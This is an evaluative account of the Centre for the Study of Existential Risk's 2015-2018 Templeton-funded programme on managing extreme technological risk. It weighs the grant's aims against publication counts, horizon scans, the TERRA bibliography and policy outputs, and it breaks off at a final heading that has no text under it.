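# Managing Extreme Technological Risks at Cambridge: what the programme produced and what followed it

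## The 2015 to 2018 grant, its aims and the surviving records

Managing Extreme Technological Risks was a research programme at the University of Cambridge on how to study and guard against technologies that might do catastrophic harm. The university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) ran it from 2015 to 2018 with a grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF). It was CSER's first large programme, and the staff regarded it as their main project. Its achievements are hard to establish, mostly because CSER reported on the centre's work as a whole and seldom specified what this grant had paid for.

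Astronomer Royal Martin Rees, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price, then Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge, founded CSER in 2012. Hebden (2015), in *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, traced the idea to a taxi ride in Copenhagen in 2011, when Tallinn told Price how much of his time went into persuading people to take the risks of AI seriously. Price and Rees later arranged for Tallinn to lecture in Cambridge, where the three agreed to start a centre. For its first three years CSER was mostly a website, a network and a board of eminent advisers, whom the founders had chosen partly, Price admitted, to counter any "perception of flakiness". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh joined in November 2012 to build up the organisation and later became its executive director. The first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, a month before the Templeton grant began (Centre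 for the Study of Existential Risk, *About us*). By August 2016 the research staff had grown from one to eight (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2016). The programme and the centre's research staff therefore grew at the same time, which is a large part of why their achievements are hard to separate.

### Existential, catastrophic and technological risk

CSER uses "existential risk" for a risk of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. "Global catastrophic risk" is the broader term, for very great harm across the world that need not end in extinction. *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh's introduction to a special issue of the journal *Futures*, gives a stricter definition of existential risk. Its definition, which follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, covers risks that threaten the premature extinction of intelligent life that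 began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of that life's potential. Whether a risk is existential therefore depends on whether recovery would remain possible.

In *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, a set of interviews for the funder, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Price used "existential" more loosely than Bostrom, to also cover anything that set humanity back to the dark ages. A collapse from which people recovered after some centuries would seem to be existential by Price's definition but only catastrophic by Bostrom's. Price said that an engineered pandemic that killed millions would be catastrophic but not existential, whereas a new virus that attacked every species of grass might be existential, because so much else depends on grass.

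Price also had mixed feelings about how much the distinction mattered. In its favour, Price cited the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that most people see little difference between a disease that kills 98 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone, but that the last two percent carry the whole future, and perhaps many billions of lives. But Price also observed that the research questions on either side of the line are nearly the same, and that the people a centre would want to recruit had interests on both sides. CSER followed the practical advice not to confine itself to one side, so one cannot fault the programme's research simply for studying a risk that most of humanity would survive.

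The Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF) and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) used the term "extreme technological risk" for catastrophic risks that arise from human technology. TWCF's grant record, *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, contrasts these with natural risks such as asteroid impacts. It treats nuclear war as the familiar case and is mainly concerned with newer technologies, especially biotechnology and AI, which might put the power to do catastrophic harm into very few hands or, in the case of AI, take that power out of human hands altogether. CSER's page on the programme refers more broadly to risks from "human technology and activity" and includes climate change and ecological collapse. The related works on that page include a paper on how to prevent supervolcanic eruptions, which are a natural hazard.

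### The terms of the grant

TWCF awarded $2,744,668 under grant 0128 for the period from 1 October 2015 to 30 September 2018, or roughly $915,000 a year. The foundation lists Price as the director and the University of Cambridge as the institution.

Ó hÉigeartaigh said in the funder's interviews that the grant paid for five postdoctoral researchers and the involvement of more senior academics who advised them. The research included decision theory as it applies to AI, responsible innovation, and horizon scanning, in which experts propose, score and select emerging issues that deserve attention. The grant also helped to pay for CSER's first international conference, in December 2016. Other funders paid for several of the people who worked alongside the five, including specialists in synthetic biology, environmental tipping points and AI policy. Ó hÉigeartaigh described the programme as the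 interdisciplinary core of a larger suite of projects, and gave TWCF much of the credit for making that suite possible. This seems a fair description of how a young centre grows. But because the funding was mixed, a paper by a CSER researcher from these years may have come entirely from the grant, or its author may only have worked near someone the grant funded.

TWCF's record shows no extension of the grant beyond its three years, and no other public document mentions one. Several later documents still describe the programme as active. In its six-month report of autumn 2018, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2018) announced that a new postdoctoral researcher, Luke Kemp, would work on the programme's horizon-scanning strand and lead a workshop the following autumn. The programme was still one of CSER's four research areas in its *Six Month Report* (2019) and in the report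 it issued that September. Between those two reports, CSER published a job advertisement, *Research Associate in Responsible Innovation and Extreme Technological Risk* (2019), which offered twelve months' funding without naming the funder. Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy also listed the programme under current research on its page *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*.

TWCF may have let CSER spend leftover money after the closing date, which is common with research grants and often leaves no public record. Or CSER may have kept the programme's name for a line of research and paid for it from other sources. The surviving documents don't show which explanation is right, though other funding seems more likely for work that began in late 2019, a year after the grant ended. TWCF's later support was not an extension of the grant. When CSER reported in early 2020 that it had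 hired staff for A Science of Global Risk, it called this a new Templeton project. The only documented end date for the first grant is 30 September 2018.

### What the programme set out to do

TWCF's description of the project is in the first person plural, so the Cambridge applicants presumably wrote it. It contains no numerical targets. Taken apart, it yields four aims and a hope:

1. Start from a preliminary model of what the study and management of extreme technological risk require, and refine it by putting parts of it into practice.
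2. Produce scientific papers.
3. Establish best practices for reducing extreme technological risk.
4. Build a much larger community of academics, technologists and policymakers who know that these risks need managing, and deepen their grasp of what that involves.
5. As a hope, substantially reduce the long-term risk that humanity's own technology will wipe it out.

A report by CSER could be enough to establish whether the programme produced papers, because anyone can look up a paper in its journal and may find the grant named in the acknowledgements. The applicants didn't promise a number, so even a handful of papers would satisfy the wording of their aim. Whether the papers were any good is a more interesting question.

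Showing that CSER refined the model is less straightforward, because a report would have to describe the version the researchers began with, the version they ended with, and what they learned in between. TWCF's description mentions the model's "components" without naming them, and CSER's programme page mentions only a systematic approach to identifying, managing and mitigating this class of risk. The page also states a hypothesis that collaborative, interdisciplinary study within one centre, with strong links to technologists and policymakers, will uncover new insights. It is hard to see how the programme could have tested this, since the same people might have found new insights just as readily in their home departments, and the project had no such group for comparison.

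The aim to "establish" best practices is hard to assess. Price told Hebden in 2015 that CSER's overall goal was to write a manual, "metaphorically speaking", for managing risks of this kind. A report could easily show that CSER's researchers had drafted guidance, but showing that anyone had put it into practice would also take evidence from the laboratories, companies or regulators that adopted it.

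There is at least a rough baseline for the growth of the community. Rees estimated in the funder's interviews that a few dozen people at most were thinking about extreme risks. (The interviews seem to date from 2017, since Ó hÉigeartaigh places the 2016 defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol in the previous year.) CSER could count its staff, its visitors and the people at its workshops, and show that the numbers rose. Finding out whether policymakers understood the problem better afterwards would take something like a survey. Many other groups were also recruiting. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves list half a dozen other organisations in the field that started between 2003 and 2016, at Oxford, Kyoto and Freiburg among other places, so a larger community in 2018 is weak evidence of what any one of them achieved.

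No report could show that the programme had reduced the long-term risk. Asked about synthetic biology and AI, Price put the risk from each between "naught" and 10 percent, but called this a philosopher's rough guess from talking to people who knew more. Rees thought that researchers would more than justify their funding if they lowered the probability of a catastrophe by one part in a thousand. He may well be right, but a reduction that small would be impossible to detect within Price's range. The absence of a catastrophe between 2015 and 2018 is not evidence that the programme worked either, since nobody expected one in those three years. It seems more reasonable to read this last item as the reason for the project than as a result CSER could be held to account for.

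### The records and what they can prove

Evidence about the programme comes from CSER's reports on itself, the programme's research, outside assessments of that research, and records of funding and staff.

CSER's reports are the fullest source on what happened and when. Most are public versions of reports to the board that oversaw the centre, such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Six Month Report* (2018), which covers November 2017 to May 2018. They are reliable enough on matters a reader can check elsewhere, such as publications, appointments and events, but much weaker on influence. In the autumn 2018 report, for instance, CSER explained that it had contributed to an ethics framework for AI start-ups in order to nudge companies while they were still easy to influence. That is good evidence of what CSER intended, but it doesn't show what the start-ups did. CSER also had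 an interest in looking productive, since some of its readers were potential donors. In its summer 2016 update, which has a section on fundraising priorities, CSER warned that without new grants the centre's overall funding would end in September 2018.

The research works can show what the programme contributed to knowledge, but neither available list reliably identifies which works belong to it. CSER's programme page includes papers by outside authors with no evident tie to the grant except that they appeared in the special issue of *Futures*, such as a study of how Korean cities adapt to climate change. TWCF's grant record links only eight outputs, including a horizon scan of biological engineering, a review of methods for estimating the likelihood of existential hazards, and a philosophical paper on whether people can assign probabilities to their own actions while still deciding what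 to do. TWCF's list is certainly incomplete, because it omits Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh's introduction, in which they thank the foundation for making possible the 2016 conference and "a number of the publications" in the issue, without specifying which ones. An acknowledgement in the paper itself is therefore the best proof that the grant supported a given work. The judgement of people outside CSER is better evidence of whether the work was sound or useful than anything CSER wrote about it.

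Funding and staff records are reliable for names, sums and dates, and they can show whether the research continued. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Fundraising Success*, for example, announces a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust for 2019 to 2024 and thanks ten benefactors by name, including TWCF. The centre had evidently survived the date on which Ó hÉigeartaigh feared its money would run out. TWCF also paid for a successor programme, *A Science of Global Risk*. Its renewed support is some evidence that the earlier programme went well, since funders rarely return to a project that disappointed them. But funders also give money because a new proposal is promising or because they care about the subject, so later grants do not establish that the earlier aims were met.

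### Whether CSER published annual reports

No series of annual CSER reports for 2015 to 2018 appears to exist. The closest substitute is Ó hÉigeartaigh's summer 2016 update on the Effective Altruism Forum, which covers the twelve months since CSER secured its grant funding. No yearly updates followed it. *CSER Quarterly Report April 2017* (2017) covers one winter and the university term that followed, and by 2018 CSER was reporting about every six months. The intervals were still irregular in 2022. *CSER Report January* (2022) covers three months, and *CSER Report April* (2022) covers five.

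Comparable organisations published yearly accounts at the time. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute issued an annual review for 2016, and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that gave CSER's conference a supplementary grant, published its *FLI 2016 Annual Report* in 2017. A staff shortage may explain why CSER did not do the same. Ó hÉigeartaigh complained in 2016 that the centre was badly short of people for communications and administration, and that most of its grants did not allow it to hire them.

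The programme's output is awkward to count without annual reports. Finding a figure for a single year means adding up reports that cover periods of different lengths. A total for the grant is also difficult because the autumn 2018 report doesn't separate the months before the grant closed on 30 September from those after. Papers also take time to write and to pass peer review. In April 2017, halfway through the grant, CSER described its research projects as only beginning "to bear fruit", so some of the work TWCF paid for will have been published after the grant ended.

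## What CSER's periodic reports record

CSER's own staff wrote the periodic reports. Ó hÉigeartaigh signed the summer 2016 update as executive director, and Haydn Belfield (2019), the academic project manager, posted the *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report April—September 2019* on the Effective Altruism Forum. CSER prepared the May 2018 report for its Management Committee and the October 2018 and April 2019 reports for its Management Board. The internal versions may have included figures on spending or particular grants that outsiders never saw.

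A typical report opens with a list of highlights, which contains most of the totals, and then covers policy meetings, talks, media appearances, new staff, events and publications. The totals count what people at the centre did. In the four fully itemised reports from October 2018 to February 2020, CSER sometimes grouped the publications by topic or type but never by the grant that paid for them.

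### The first two years of the grant

Neither of the two reports from the programme's first two years has a total for papers. In CSER's summer 2016 update, Ó hÉigeartaigh listed one published paper, on horizon scanning and ways of combining expert judgements, and several on decision theory, one of them under review. Most of the other work was still in preparation, as were seven workshops for the autumn. In the April 2017 report, CSER put published and submitted papers in a single unnumbered group. No report seems to cover May to October 2017. Totals therefore exist for only about the last eleven of the grant's 36 months.

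### The totals by period

The table starts with the first report that includes totals. Rows from 2019 onwards cover periods after the grant closed and are there for comparison. Dashes mark missing figures, not zeros.

| Period | Papers | Books | Policy reports | Workshops | Lectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2017–May 2018 | 17 | 1 | – | 3, plus a conference | 4 |
| May–Oct 2018 | 12, plus a special issue of 15 | 1 | – | 5 | 2 |
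| Nov 2018–Apr 2019 | 7, plus a special issue | 1 | 1 | "several" | – |
| Apr–Sept 2019 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 | – |
| Oct 2019–Jan 2020 | 6 | – | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Jan–June 2020 | 7 | – | – | – | – |
| May–Sept 2020 | 9 | – | 2 briefs, 4 evidence submissions | 2 | – |
| May–Sept 2021 | 12 | – | 5 | – | – |
| Sept–Dec 2021 | 10 | – | 5 | – | – |
| Jan–Mar 2022 | 5 | – | 4 | – | – |
| Apr–Aug 2022 | 7, plus 2 preprints and a comment piece | – | – | a conference | 1 |

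CSER's reports list 17 papers in one six-month period, 12 in the next six months and 7 in the following five, and no later period reaches 17. These counts are not reliable evidence that research slowed when the Templeton funding ended.

Papers often take a year or more to appear, so most of those published in the winter of 2018–19 probably came from research done during the grant. CSER also kept changing what it counted as a paper.

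### What counts as a paper

The effect of the counting rule is clearest in the October 2018 report, the first after the grant ended, because CSER itemised the publications. In the highlights, CSER reports twelve papers and, separately, a special issue of the journal *Futures* with fifteen. But the list includes only nine papers outside that special issue. CSER presumably reached twelve by adding the three *Futures* articles by its own researchers.

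The two headline figures therefore add up to 27 papers, but only 24 are distinct. Excluding the papers by outside authors in *Futures* leaves twelve. Of these, one is a preprint, two are introductions to special issues and three are book chapters, which leaves six research articles in journals or conference proceedings. CSER's contribution to these six varies. One, a study of high-yield farming, has 28 authors, including CSER's Tatsuya Amano. Only one of the six, Yang Liu and Huw Price's paper on deliberation and prediction, is also on the funder's list of outputs from the grant.

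Other reports count publications differently. The April 2019 count of seven papers excludes a guest editorial, although the October 2018 count of twelve seems to include two introductions much like it. CSER classified preprints even less consistently. It counted one as a paper in October 2018 and another as a policy report in February 2020, grouped preprints with reports later that year, and counted them separately in 2022.

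The label "peer-reviewed" in CSER's 2020 highlights is also unclear. The six peer-reviewed papers of February 2020 include a workshop paper and a book chapter. The nine of May to September 2020 include one on Cambridge's divestment from fossil fuels, which seems to be the same work that CSER listed further down under "Reports and preprints".

Books have a similar problem. The October 2018 report lists Martin Rees's *On the Future* among its highlights but not in its publications list. It also announced four books for early 2019. By April, one had come out and CSER announced the other three again. Two of those three were then among the highlights in September. Adding up the announcements would count some books two or three times.

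### Overlapping periods and slips

Several reports cover some of the same weeks. The April and September 2019 reports both include two workshops from the first week of April, one on ethics in mathematics and one on trust in AI development. A talk that Catherine Rhodes gave on 19 September 2019 is in both the September report and the next one. Two reports also cover September 2021. CSER (2022) and CSER each list a paper on future foods, which may be the same paper.

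The dates of the 2020 reporting periods are particularly unclear. CSER's report for January to June describes its highlights as those of the last six months, but CSER called it a "Four Month Report" on its news page. In the next report, CSER gave the earlier period as January to May and the new one as May to September, so the two reports overlap by one or two months, depending on which dates are right.

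The reports contain some harmless slips. The April 2019 report dates a parliamentary event on pandemics to November 2019, seven months later, but CSER must have meant November 2018. The same report is called a "Six Month Report" but covers "the last five months", and it misspells the surname of David Pitt-Watson, who co-wrote a report on business school rankings, as Pitt-Watterson. The October 2018 report describes a November visit to Geneva in the past tense, so CSER probably finished the public version after the board had received its own. Both 2021 reports present their contents as highlights of "the last three months", although one covers five months and the other four. None of this suggests that CSER invented anything, but the staff evidently didn't check dates closely, and a difference of one or two between periods means little.

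The only outside total to compare with the reports also comes from Cambridge. *Existential Risk*, the university's case study for the UK's 2021 assessment of university research, credits CSER with two international conferences, over 35 expert workshops and over 60 visitors. The workshop counts in the reports up to September 2020 add up to only 21. The difference is unsurprising because CSER gave no totals for the workshops of 2016 and 2017 or for those of the winter of 2018–19. Adding up the reports' figures therefore understates how many events the centre held.

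### Audience figures

From October 2018 to September 2020 CSER also published the size of its online audience, with starting points from late 2016.

| Date | Newsletter subscribers | Twitter followers | Facebook followers | Website visitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | 4,863 | 778 | 627 | – |
| Oct 2018 | 6,394 | 5,184 | 2,049 | 53,726 since Aug 2017 |
| Apr 2019 | 6,602 | 6,343 | 2,208 | 14,000 in 90 days |
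| Sept 2019 | 6,942 | 7,842 | 2,537 | 11,243 in two months |
| Feb 2020 | over 7,000 | 8,542 | 2,701 | 12,202 in two months |
| Sept 2020 | 7,615 | 10,450 | 3,001 | 9,347 in two months |

The newsletter's subscriber count is the most useful of these series, because people have to sign up and CSER reported it the same way each time. It rose by 31 percent in the two years to October 2018 and by 19 percent in the next two years. The first period fell almost entirely within the grant. CSER's Twitter following grew much faster, but from a very low base.

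The website figures are harder to compare because CSER kept changing the period they covered. The last three all cover two months, and visitors fell by 23 percent between February and September 2020. CSER nevertheless introduced the September figures by saying it was reaching "more and more people".

All of these numbers measure contact with CSER's material. They don't measure how many subscribers opened the newsletter, how many people followed CSER on two platforms, or how many were the academics, technologists and policymakers the programme hoped to reach. CSER's own channels also reached only a small part of its public audience. Articles that three of its researchers wrote for the BBC had over 1.5 million views by April 2019, more than 200 times the number of newsletter subscribers, though a view may last only a few seconds.

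### Which outputs belong to the grant

Because the reports cover the whole centre, they can include work that none of its grants supported. The two books in the row for April to September 2019 are probably an example. The economist Partha Dasgupta, who chaired CSER's Management Board, wrote or co-edited both. In a discussion under the forum copy of the April 2019 report, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the centre's leading work on biodiversity came from a "non-grant-supported professor", evidently Dasgupta.

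CSER's programme page seems a better guide because it covers only the programme. It links to about 30 works, 20 of which CSER labels as peer-reviewed papers. But one of the 20 is a ten-paper special issue of the journal *Foresight*, and eight are articles from the *Futures* issue that the October 2018 report lists separately from those by CSER's researchers. Excluding those eight leaves 12 entries. The count could arguably be 13, because Natalie Jones co-wrote one of the eight, the article on representing future generations. The University of Cambridge describes her as a CSER affiliate at the time and credits CSER researchers with supervising the paper.

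CSER did have a reason to link to the outside work, because many of the *Futures* papers began as talks at the 2016 conference, which the grant had helped to pay for. The grant also supported the 2018 conference, with supplementary funding from elsewhere, according to CSER's *CCCR 2018*. These conferences are among the few events in the reports that one can tie to the grant with confidence. Still, paying for a conference where someone presents a paper is a much smaller contribution than paying for the research.

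The Templeton World Charity Foundation's own list of eight works has the opposite fault. At least two of the eight appear in CSER's reports for periods after the grant: a review of methods for estimating existential hazards, in the February 2020 report, and a second horizon scan of bioengineering, in the report for May to September 2020. CSER held the workshop for that second scan in October 2019, a year after the grant closed on 30 September 2018. That date is therefore not a simple cutoff for the programme's output, and the later rows of the table cannot be cleanly compared with the earlier ones.

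Templeton money was also still paying for related work at that point. CSER had advertised a twelve-month post in responsible innovation and extreme technological risk without naming a funder, but its September 2019 report named TWCF as the main one. This makes it less likely that other funders kept the work going long after the programme ended than it seemed from the advertisement alone. CSER did not specify whether the money was left over from the first grant or came from the second.

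The funder, TWCF, lists eight papers from the programme, but its list is incomplete, so eight is probably too low. CSER's programme page gives 12 or 13 on a strict reading and 20 on a generous one. The periodic reports record 29 for roughly the last year of the grant, but that figure covers the whole centre. A firm figure would require checking the acknowledgements of every paper that CSER's researchers published from 2015 until at least 2020.

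## How far the aims were met: the research and what others made of it

The programme produced scientific papers, and the best documented of them describe methods for anticipating, cataloguing and measuring risks. There is also decent evidence that it brought researchers together. The evidence that CSER established best practices or changed policy is much thinner, and most of it comes from CSER's own staff.

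### The 2017 horizon scan

*A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) reported a horizon scan with an unusually firm tie to the grant. The paper's funding statement lists the grant, TWCF0128, as support for three authors, all from CSER. TWCF and the European Research Council jointly paid for the workshop.

The 27 participants worked in science, industry, security and policy. Each submitted two to five issues that might have a large effect on society. The organisers asked for a moderate level of detail, because broad topics such as the regulation of bioengineering tend to score well but are too vague to act on. Merging the duplicates left 70 issues. Participants then scored every issue anonymously from 1 to 1,000 for a combination of plausibility, novelty and likely impact over roughly 20 years, and noted whether they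 had heard of it.

Some people score generously and others harshly, so the organisers standardised the results. They subtracted each person's average from that person's scores and divided the results by the standard deviation of those scores. They ranked the issues by average standardised score and cut the list to 34, after letting participants save issues they still wanted to discuss. Two or three people, usually not experts on the topic, researched each remaining issue. At a workshop in Cambridge in November 2016, the group discussed all 34 and scored them again in private. The top 20 became the final list, apart from one merger and one swap.

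Wintle and colleagues call the agreement between participants in the first round "substantial", which seems too generous. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, was only 0.15. The median correlation between two people's rankings was 0.11, and fewer than a quarter of the pairs showed a statistically significant correlation. The scores were clearly not random, but the participants disagreed about most things before they met. However, the organisers had wanted a wide range of views, and the workshop was meant to let people change their minds.

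The journal, *eLife*, published its referees' comments, which are among the most detailed outside assessments of any work from the programme. The three referees praised the method but thought people in the field would find few surprises. They complained that all the experts came from Britain and the United States, asked who had represented the policymakers meant to use the results, and found several issue summaries imprecise. They also called the underlying Delphi technique, in which experts score anonymously and then revise their scores, "a very blunt foresight instrument".

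The authors put "transatlantic" in the title, rewrote the weak summaries and added a discussion of the Delphi method's faults. They refused to rank the 20 issues because no issue had scored significantly better than the six immediately below it. That reason was statistically sound, but a list sorted only by time horizon doesn't answer one referee's question about how a science funder should spend an extra $50 million.

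### The 2020 repeat

*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) repeated the exercise with 38 participants, half of them new, and a broader definition of bioengineering. The group began with 83 issues, cut them to 41 and settled on 20 at a workshop in October 2019, which 25 of the 38 attended. The organisers secretly appointed four devil's advocates. Two proposed more speculative issues at the start, and the other two argued against the prevailing view at the workshop. The first pair proposed nine issues, of which six reached the shortlist and four the final list.

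Discussion changed the results a great deal. Eleven of the final 20 issues had ranked outside the top 20 in the first round, as had four of the final top five. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberation worked, but it doesn't show that the new scores were better. Discussion also did little to increase novelty. On average, 69 percent of participants had already heard of an issue on the final list, compared with 71 percent for the shortlist.

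The new group was more international, but China is not among the countries listed, although Wintle and colleagues had singled out its absence as a gap. Industry and policymakers were still under-represented.

By 2020 some of the 2017 issues could also be compared with events. The first group had placed human genome editing among the issues most relevant within five years, and in November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls with edited genomes. The group had also identified vaccine "platforms" that developers can adapt to new diseases, and many early COVID-19 vaccine candidates came from such platforms. But it had placed them among the issues most relevant in more than ten years' time, and the pandemic arrived just over two years later. Kemp and colleagues mention this success without remarking on the timing. A few hits selected afterwards do not establish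 a success rate, and Kemp and colleagues suggest a systematic review of the scans' accuracy as a next step.

Ó hÉigeartaigh considered the 2017 scan a very successful proof of concept. He wrote that the team presented it at a 2017 meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention, where participants said such exercises were useful because the convention struggles to keep up with the science. This account is second-hand, but it suggests that the work reached some of the right people.

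### The TERRA bibliography

Research relevant to existential risk is scattered over so many fields that nobody could read it all. In *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning*, Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues tried to make it manageable with an open bibliography called The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA). They thank TWCF for a grant without giving its number. It was presumably the first grant, because their results stop on 31 August 2018, a month before that grant closed.

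They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for phrases such as "human extinction" and "global catastrophe". Volunteers then read the titles and abstracts and judged whether each publication was about a catastrophic or existential risk. In the first ten months, 51 people screened 10,001 publications, and 2,313 of these were judged relevant by at least one person.

The volunteers agreed much more about what to leave out than about what to include. Of the 5,961 publications that at least two people assessed, 1,722 seemed relevant to at least one person but only 628 to two or more. Average agreement on the 1,722 was 56 percent, where 50 means an even split. Agreement was highest for biotechnology, at 74 percent, and did not differ significantly from the average for war and ecosystem failure.

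The team then trained a neural network on these judgements, so that it could predict which unread papers were relevant. They tested three settings on papers that people had already assessed:

| Setting | Share of relevant papers found | Share of selected papers that were relevant | Papers left for people to read, out of 2,758 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most inclusive | 96% | 24% | 1,258 |
| Middle | 75% | 33% | 696 |
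| Strictest | 50% | 50% | 243 |

The inclusive setting would more than halve the reading and miss few of the papers that the volunteers had judged relevant. The volunteers often disagreed, so the figures measure how well the network reproduces a contested judgement, and a better algorithm would not fix that.

TERRA seems most useful for alerting researchers to new papers, and Shackelford and colleagues promised little more. They warned that Scopus omits many books, including Rees's *Our Final Century*, and advised readers to use other bibliographies as well. The project outlasted the grant, and CSER's *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)* offers monthly updates from June 2019 onwards.

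### Putting numbers on existential hazards

Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods researchers had used to estimate the likelihood of existential hazards. According to the abstract reprinted in CSER (2020), they compared the methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to researchers with limited resources, and usefulness for communication and policy. No method was best on every criterion. Their sharpest finding was that people in the field still frequently cited figures from poor implementations of a method when better ones existed.

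Seth Baum, who directed the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, published a response in *Futures* in 2020. Baum thought the review valuable but pointed out that methods that are easier to use tend to give worse results. Baum also argued that decision-makers only sometimes need a probability, and that analysts should begin with the decision at hand. Beard, Rowe and Fox broadly agreed, but replied that researchers could still easily improve how they choose and apply methods. They also stressed that the meaning of a probability depends on its context.

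The disagreement matters mainly for cost. If the easy gains are real, researchers could improve many published figures by dropping the worst ones. If Baum is right about the trade-off, those gains will soon run out and someone will have to pay for slower work. Both could well be true. The two sides already knew each other's work, since CSER and Baum's institute had co-sponsored the Garrick Institute for the Risk Sciences' *International Workshop on Quantifying Global Catastrophic Risks* in September 2018.

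### Whether CSER refined its model

The programme's first aim was to refine a model of what studying and managing extreme risk requires, and none of these methods is such a model. The closest is a classification that CSER's Shahar Avin and five co-authors, including Rees, published in *Futures* in 2018. It divides the analysis of a catastrophe into three parts: the critical system that breaks down, how the damage spreads across the world, and the failure to prevent or contain it. In a pandemic, for example, the critical system would be the human body, the damage would spread through transport and human contact, and the failure would be a slow public health response.

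CSER kept using this scheme. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues later recommended it to a parliamentary committee, along with horizon scanning and a literature search system that is evidently TERRA. But the centre had not settled on a single framework, since the TERRA team had sorted publications by type of hazard, such as AI or biotechnology.

In a 2020 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, published more than a year after the grant closed, Beard and Phil Torres concluded that research on global catastrophic risk had not made enough progress towards a unified framework. They were also proposing that the foundation fund such work, which gave them a reason to stress the gap. Still, Beard was one of CSER's own researchers, and his conclusion makes it hard to call the first aim fully met.

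### The conferences and the wider community

CSER's 2016 conference had one day each on AI, environmental risks and bioengineering. The keynote speakers included the AI researcher Toby Walsh, Claire Craig of the Royal Society and Rowan Douglas of the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson. These speakers were close to the mix of academics, technologists and policy people that the grant applicants had promised to bring together.

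CSER also made room for people who disagreed with it. In the *Futures* issue that followed the conference, researchers from the Human Brain Project, a large European neuroscience programme, argued that speculation about general AI was premature and distracted from more pressing problems. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh quoted the criticism in their introduction and replied that attention to one kind of risk need not reduce attention to another.

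The second conference, at Jesus College on 17 and 18 April 2018, was about four difficulties in the field, which CSER lists as evaluation and impact, evidence, scope and focus, and communication. In the conference report, Beard and Rhodes described the event as a chance to reflect on the community's work so far and "identify what we are doing well". The organisers evidently regarded evaluating impact as an unsolved problem, so it would be unfair to attribute CSER's weak evidence on impact to carelessness alone.

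Although the numbers are small, TERRA is better evidence of a growing community than conference attendance is, because taking part was tedious. Nineteen people, eleven of them from outside CSER, each assessed at least 500 publications. Shackelford and colleagues wrote that many of the outside participants had previously been unknown to the centre.

### Policy and best practice

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018, was the best-known policy work by CSER researchers in these years. Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and CSER's Avin led a group of 26 authors from several institutions. They described how criminals, states and others might use AI for hacking, physical attacks and political manipulation. They urged policymakers to work closely with technical researchers. They also urged AI researchers to take misuse seriously, borrow practices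 from computer security and reconsider how openly they publish.

Ó hÉigeartaigh called it a landmark report that had significantly influenced the conversation. In February 2019, after the report came out, OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because of concerns about misuse, a step that resembled the report's advice. But OpenAI staff had helped write the report. The company may have followed it, or the same people may have brought their existing views to both the report and the decision. Either way, CSER can claim only a share of the credit.

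The parliamentary group for future generations is the clearest case of a recommendation being carried out. All-party parliamentary groups are informal bodies of MPs and peers that cannot make law. Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan proposed the group in their *Futures* article, and Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh report that the three launched it in January 2018. It held an event on pandemics and hired two coordinators.

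In April 2019 CSER wrote that Cambridge students "mentored by CSER researchers" had set up the group, but by February 2020 it was saying that CSER had founded it. The earlier version fits better with what Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote at the time, although CSER did serve as the group's secretariat. CSER also credited the group with enabling a campaign for a Future Generations Bill, but the launch of a campaign shows only activity in Parliament, not a change in the law.

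The advice to the UN and the EU dates from the winter after the grant closed. Researchers from CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute sent the UN's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation a paper on the international governance of AI. CSER reported that the panel chose it as one of five submissions, out of more than 150, to highlight at an online meeting. This is good evidence that the panel noticed the paper, but not that it adopted the ideas. CSER itself claimed only that the advice "may influence" policymakers.

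CSER claimed much more for its advice to the EU. Haydn Belfield and Avin responded to the draft ethics guidelines of the EU's expert group on AI and drew attention to the recommendations on malicious use. CSER then said the response had helped influence the final guidelines, "affecting behaviour across Europe". The expert group published the voluntary guidelines on 8 April 2019, the same month as CSER's report, so behaviour across Europe could hardly have changed by then. Even to show influence on the text, CSER would need to identify a passage that the experts had changed as Belfield and Avin asked, and rule out that others had asked for the same thing.

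CSER therefore has good evidence that it gave advice and some evidence that institutions paid attention. The programme aimed to establish best practices, but none of these cases shows a laboratory, company or regulator adopting a practice because of it.

### What outsiders made of the work

Outside judgements of individual papers are more informative than those of the programme. For the 2017 horizon scan, there are the referees' comments and *eLife*'s count of 54 citations and 12,745 views. That is a respectable readership, though a citation may be only a passing mention.

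A 2018 review of AI alignment research, written to help donors compare organisations, also covered CSER. Its author noted that the paper on future generations had led to the parliamentary group. Ó hÉigeartaigh thanked the author and listed 14 publications from the period, which the review had left out. Judging by their titles, only two are about AI, while four are about wildlife, biodiversity or farming. A reviewer of AI research could reasonably have omitted most of them. The exchange mostly shows that CSER's research ranged widely, which makes the centre hard to judge from within any one field.

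TWCF's public grant record contains no evaluation. The journalist Richard Sergay interviewed Ó hÉigeartaigh, Price, Rhodes and Rees for the funder's series "Stories of Impact". The interviews are useful evidence of what the four intended and believed, but all of them were describing their own centre's work.

### Why the effect on long-term risk remains unknown

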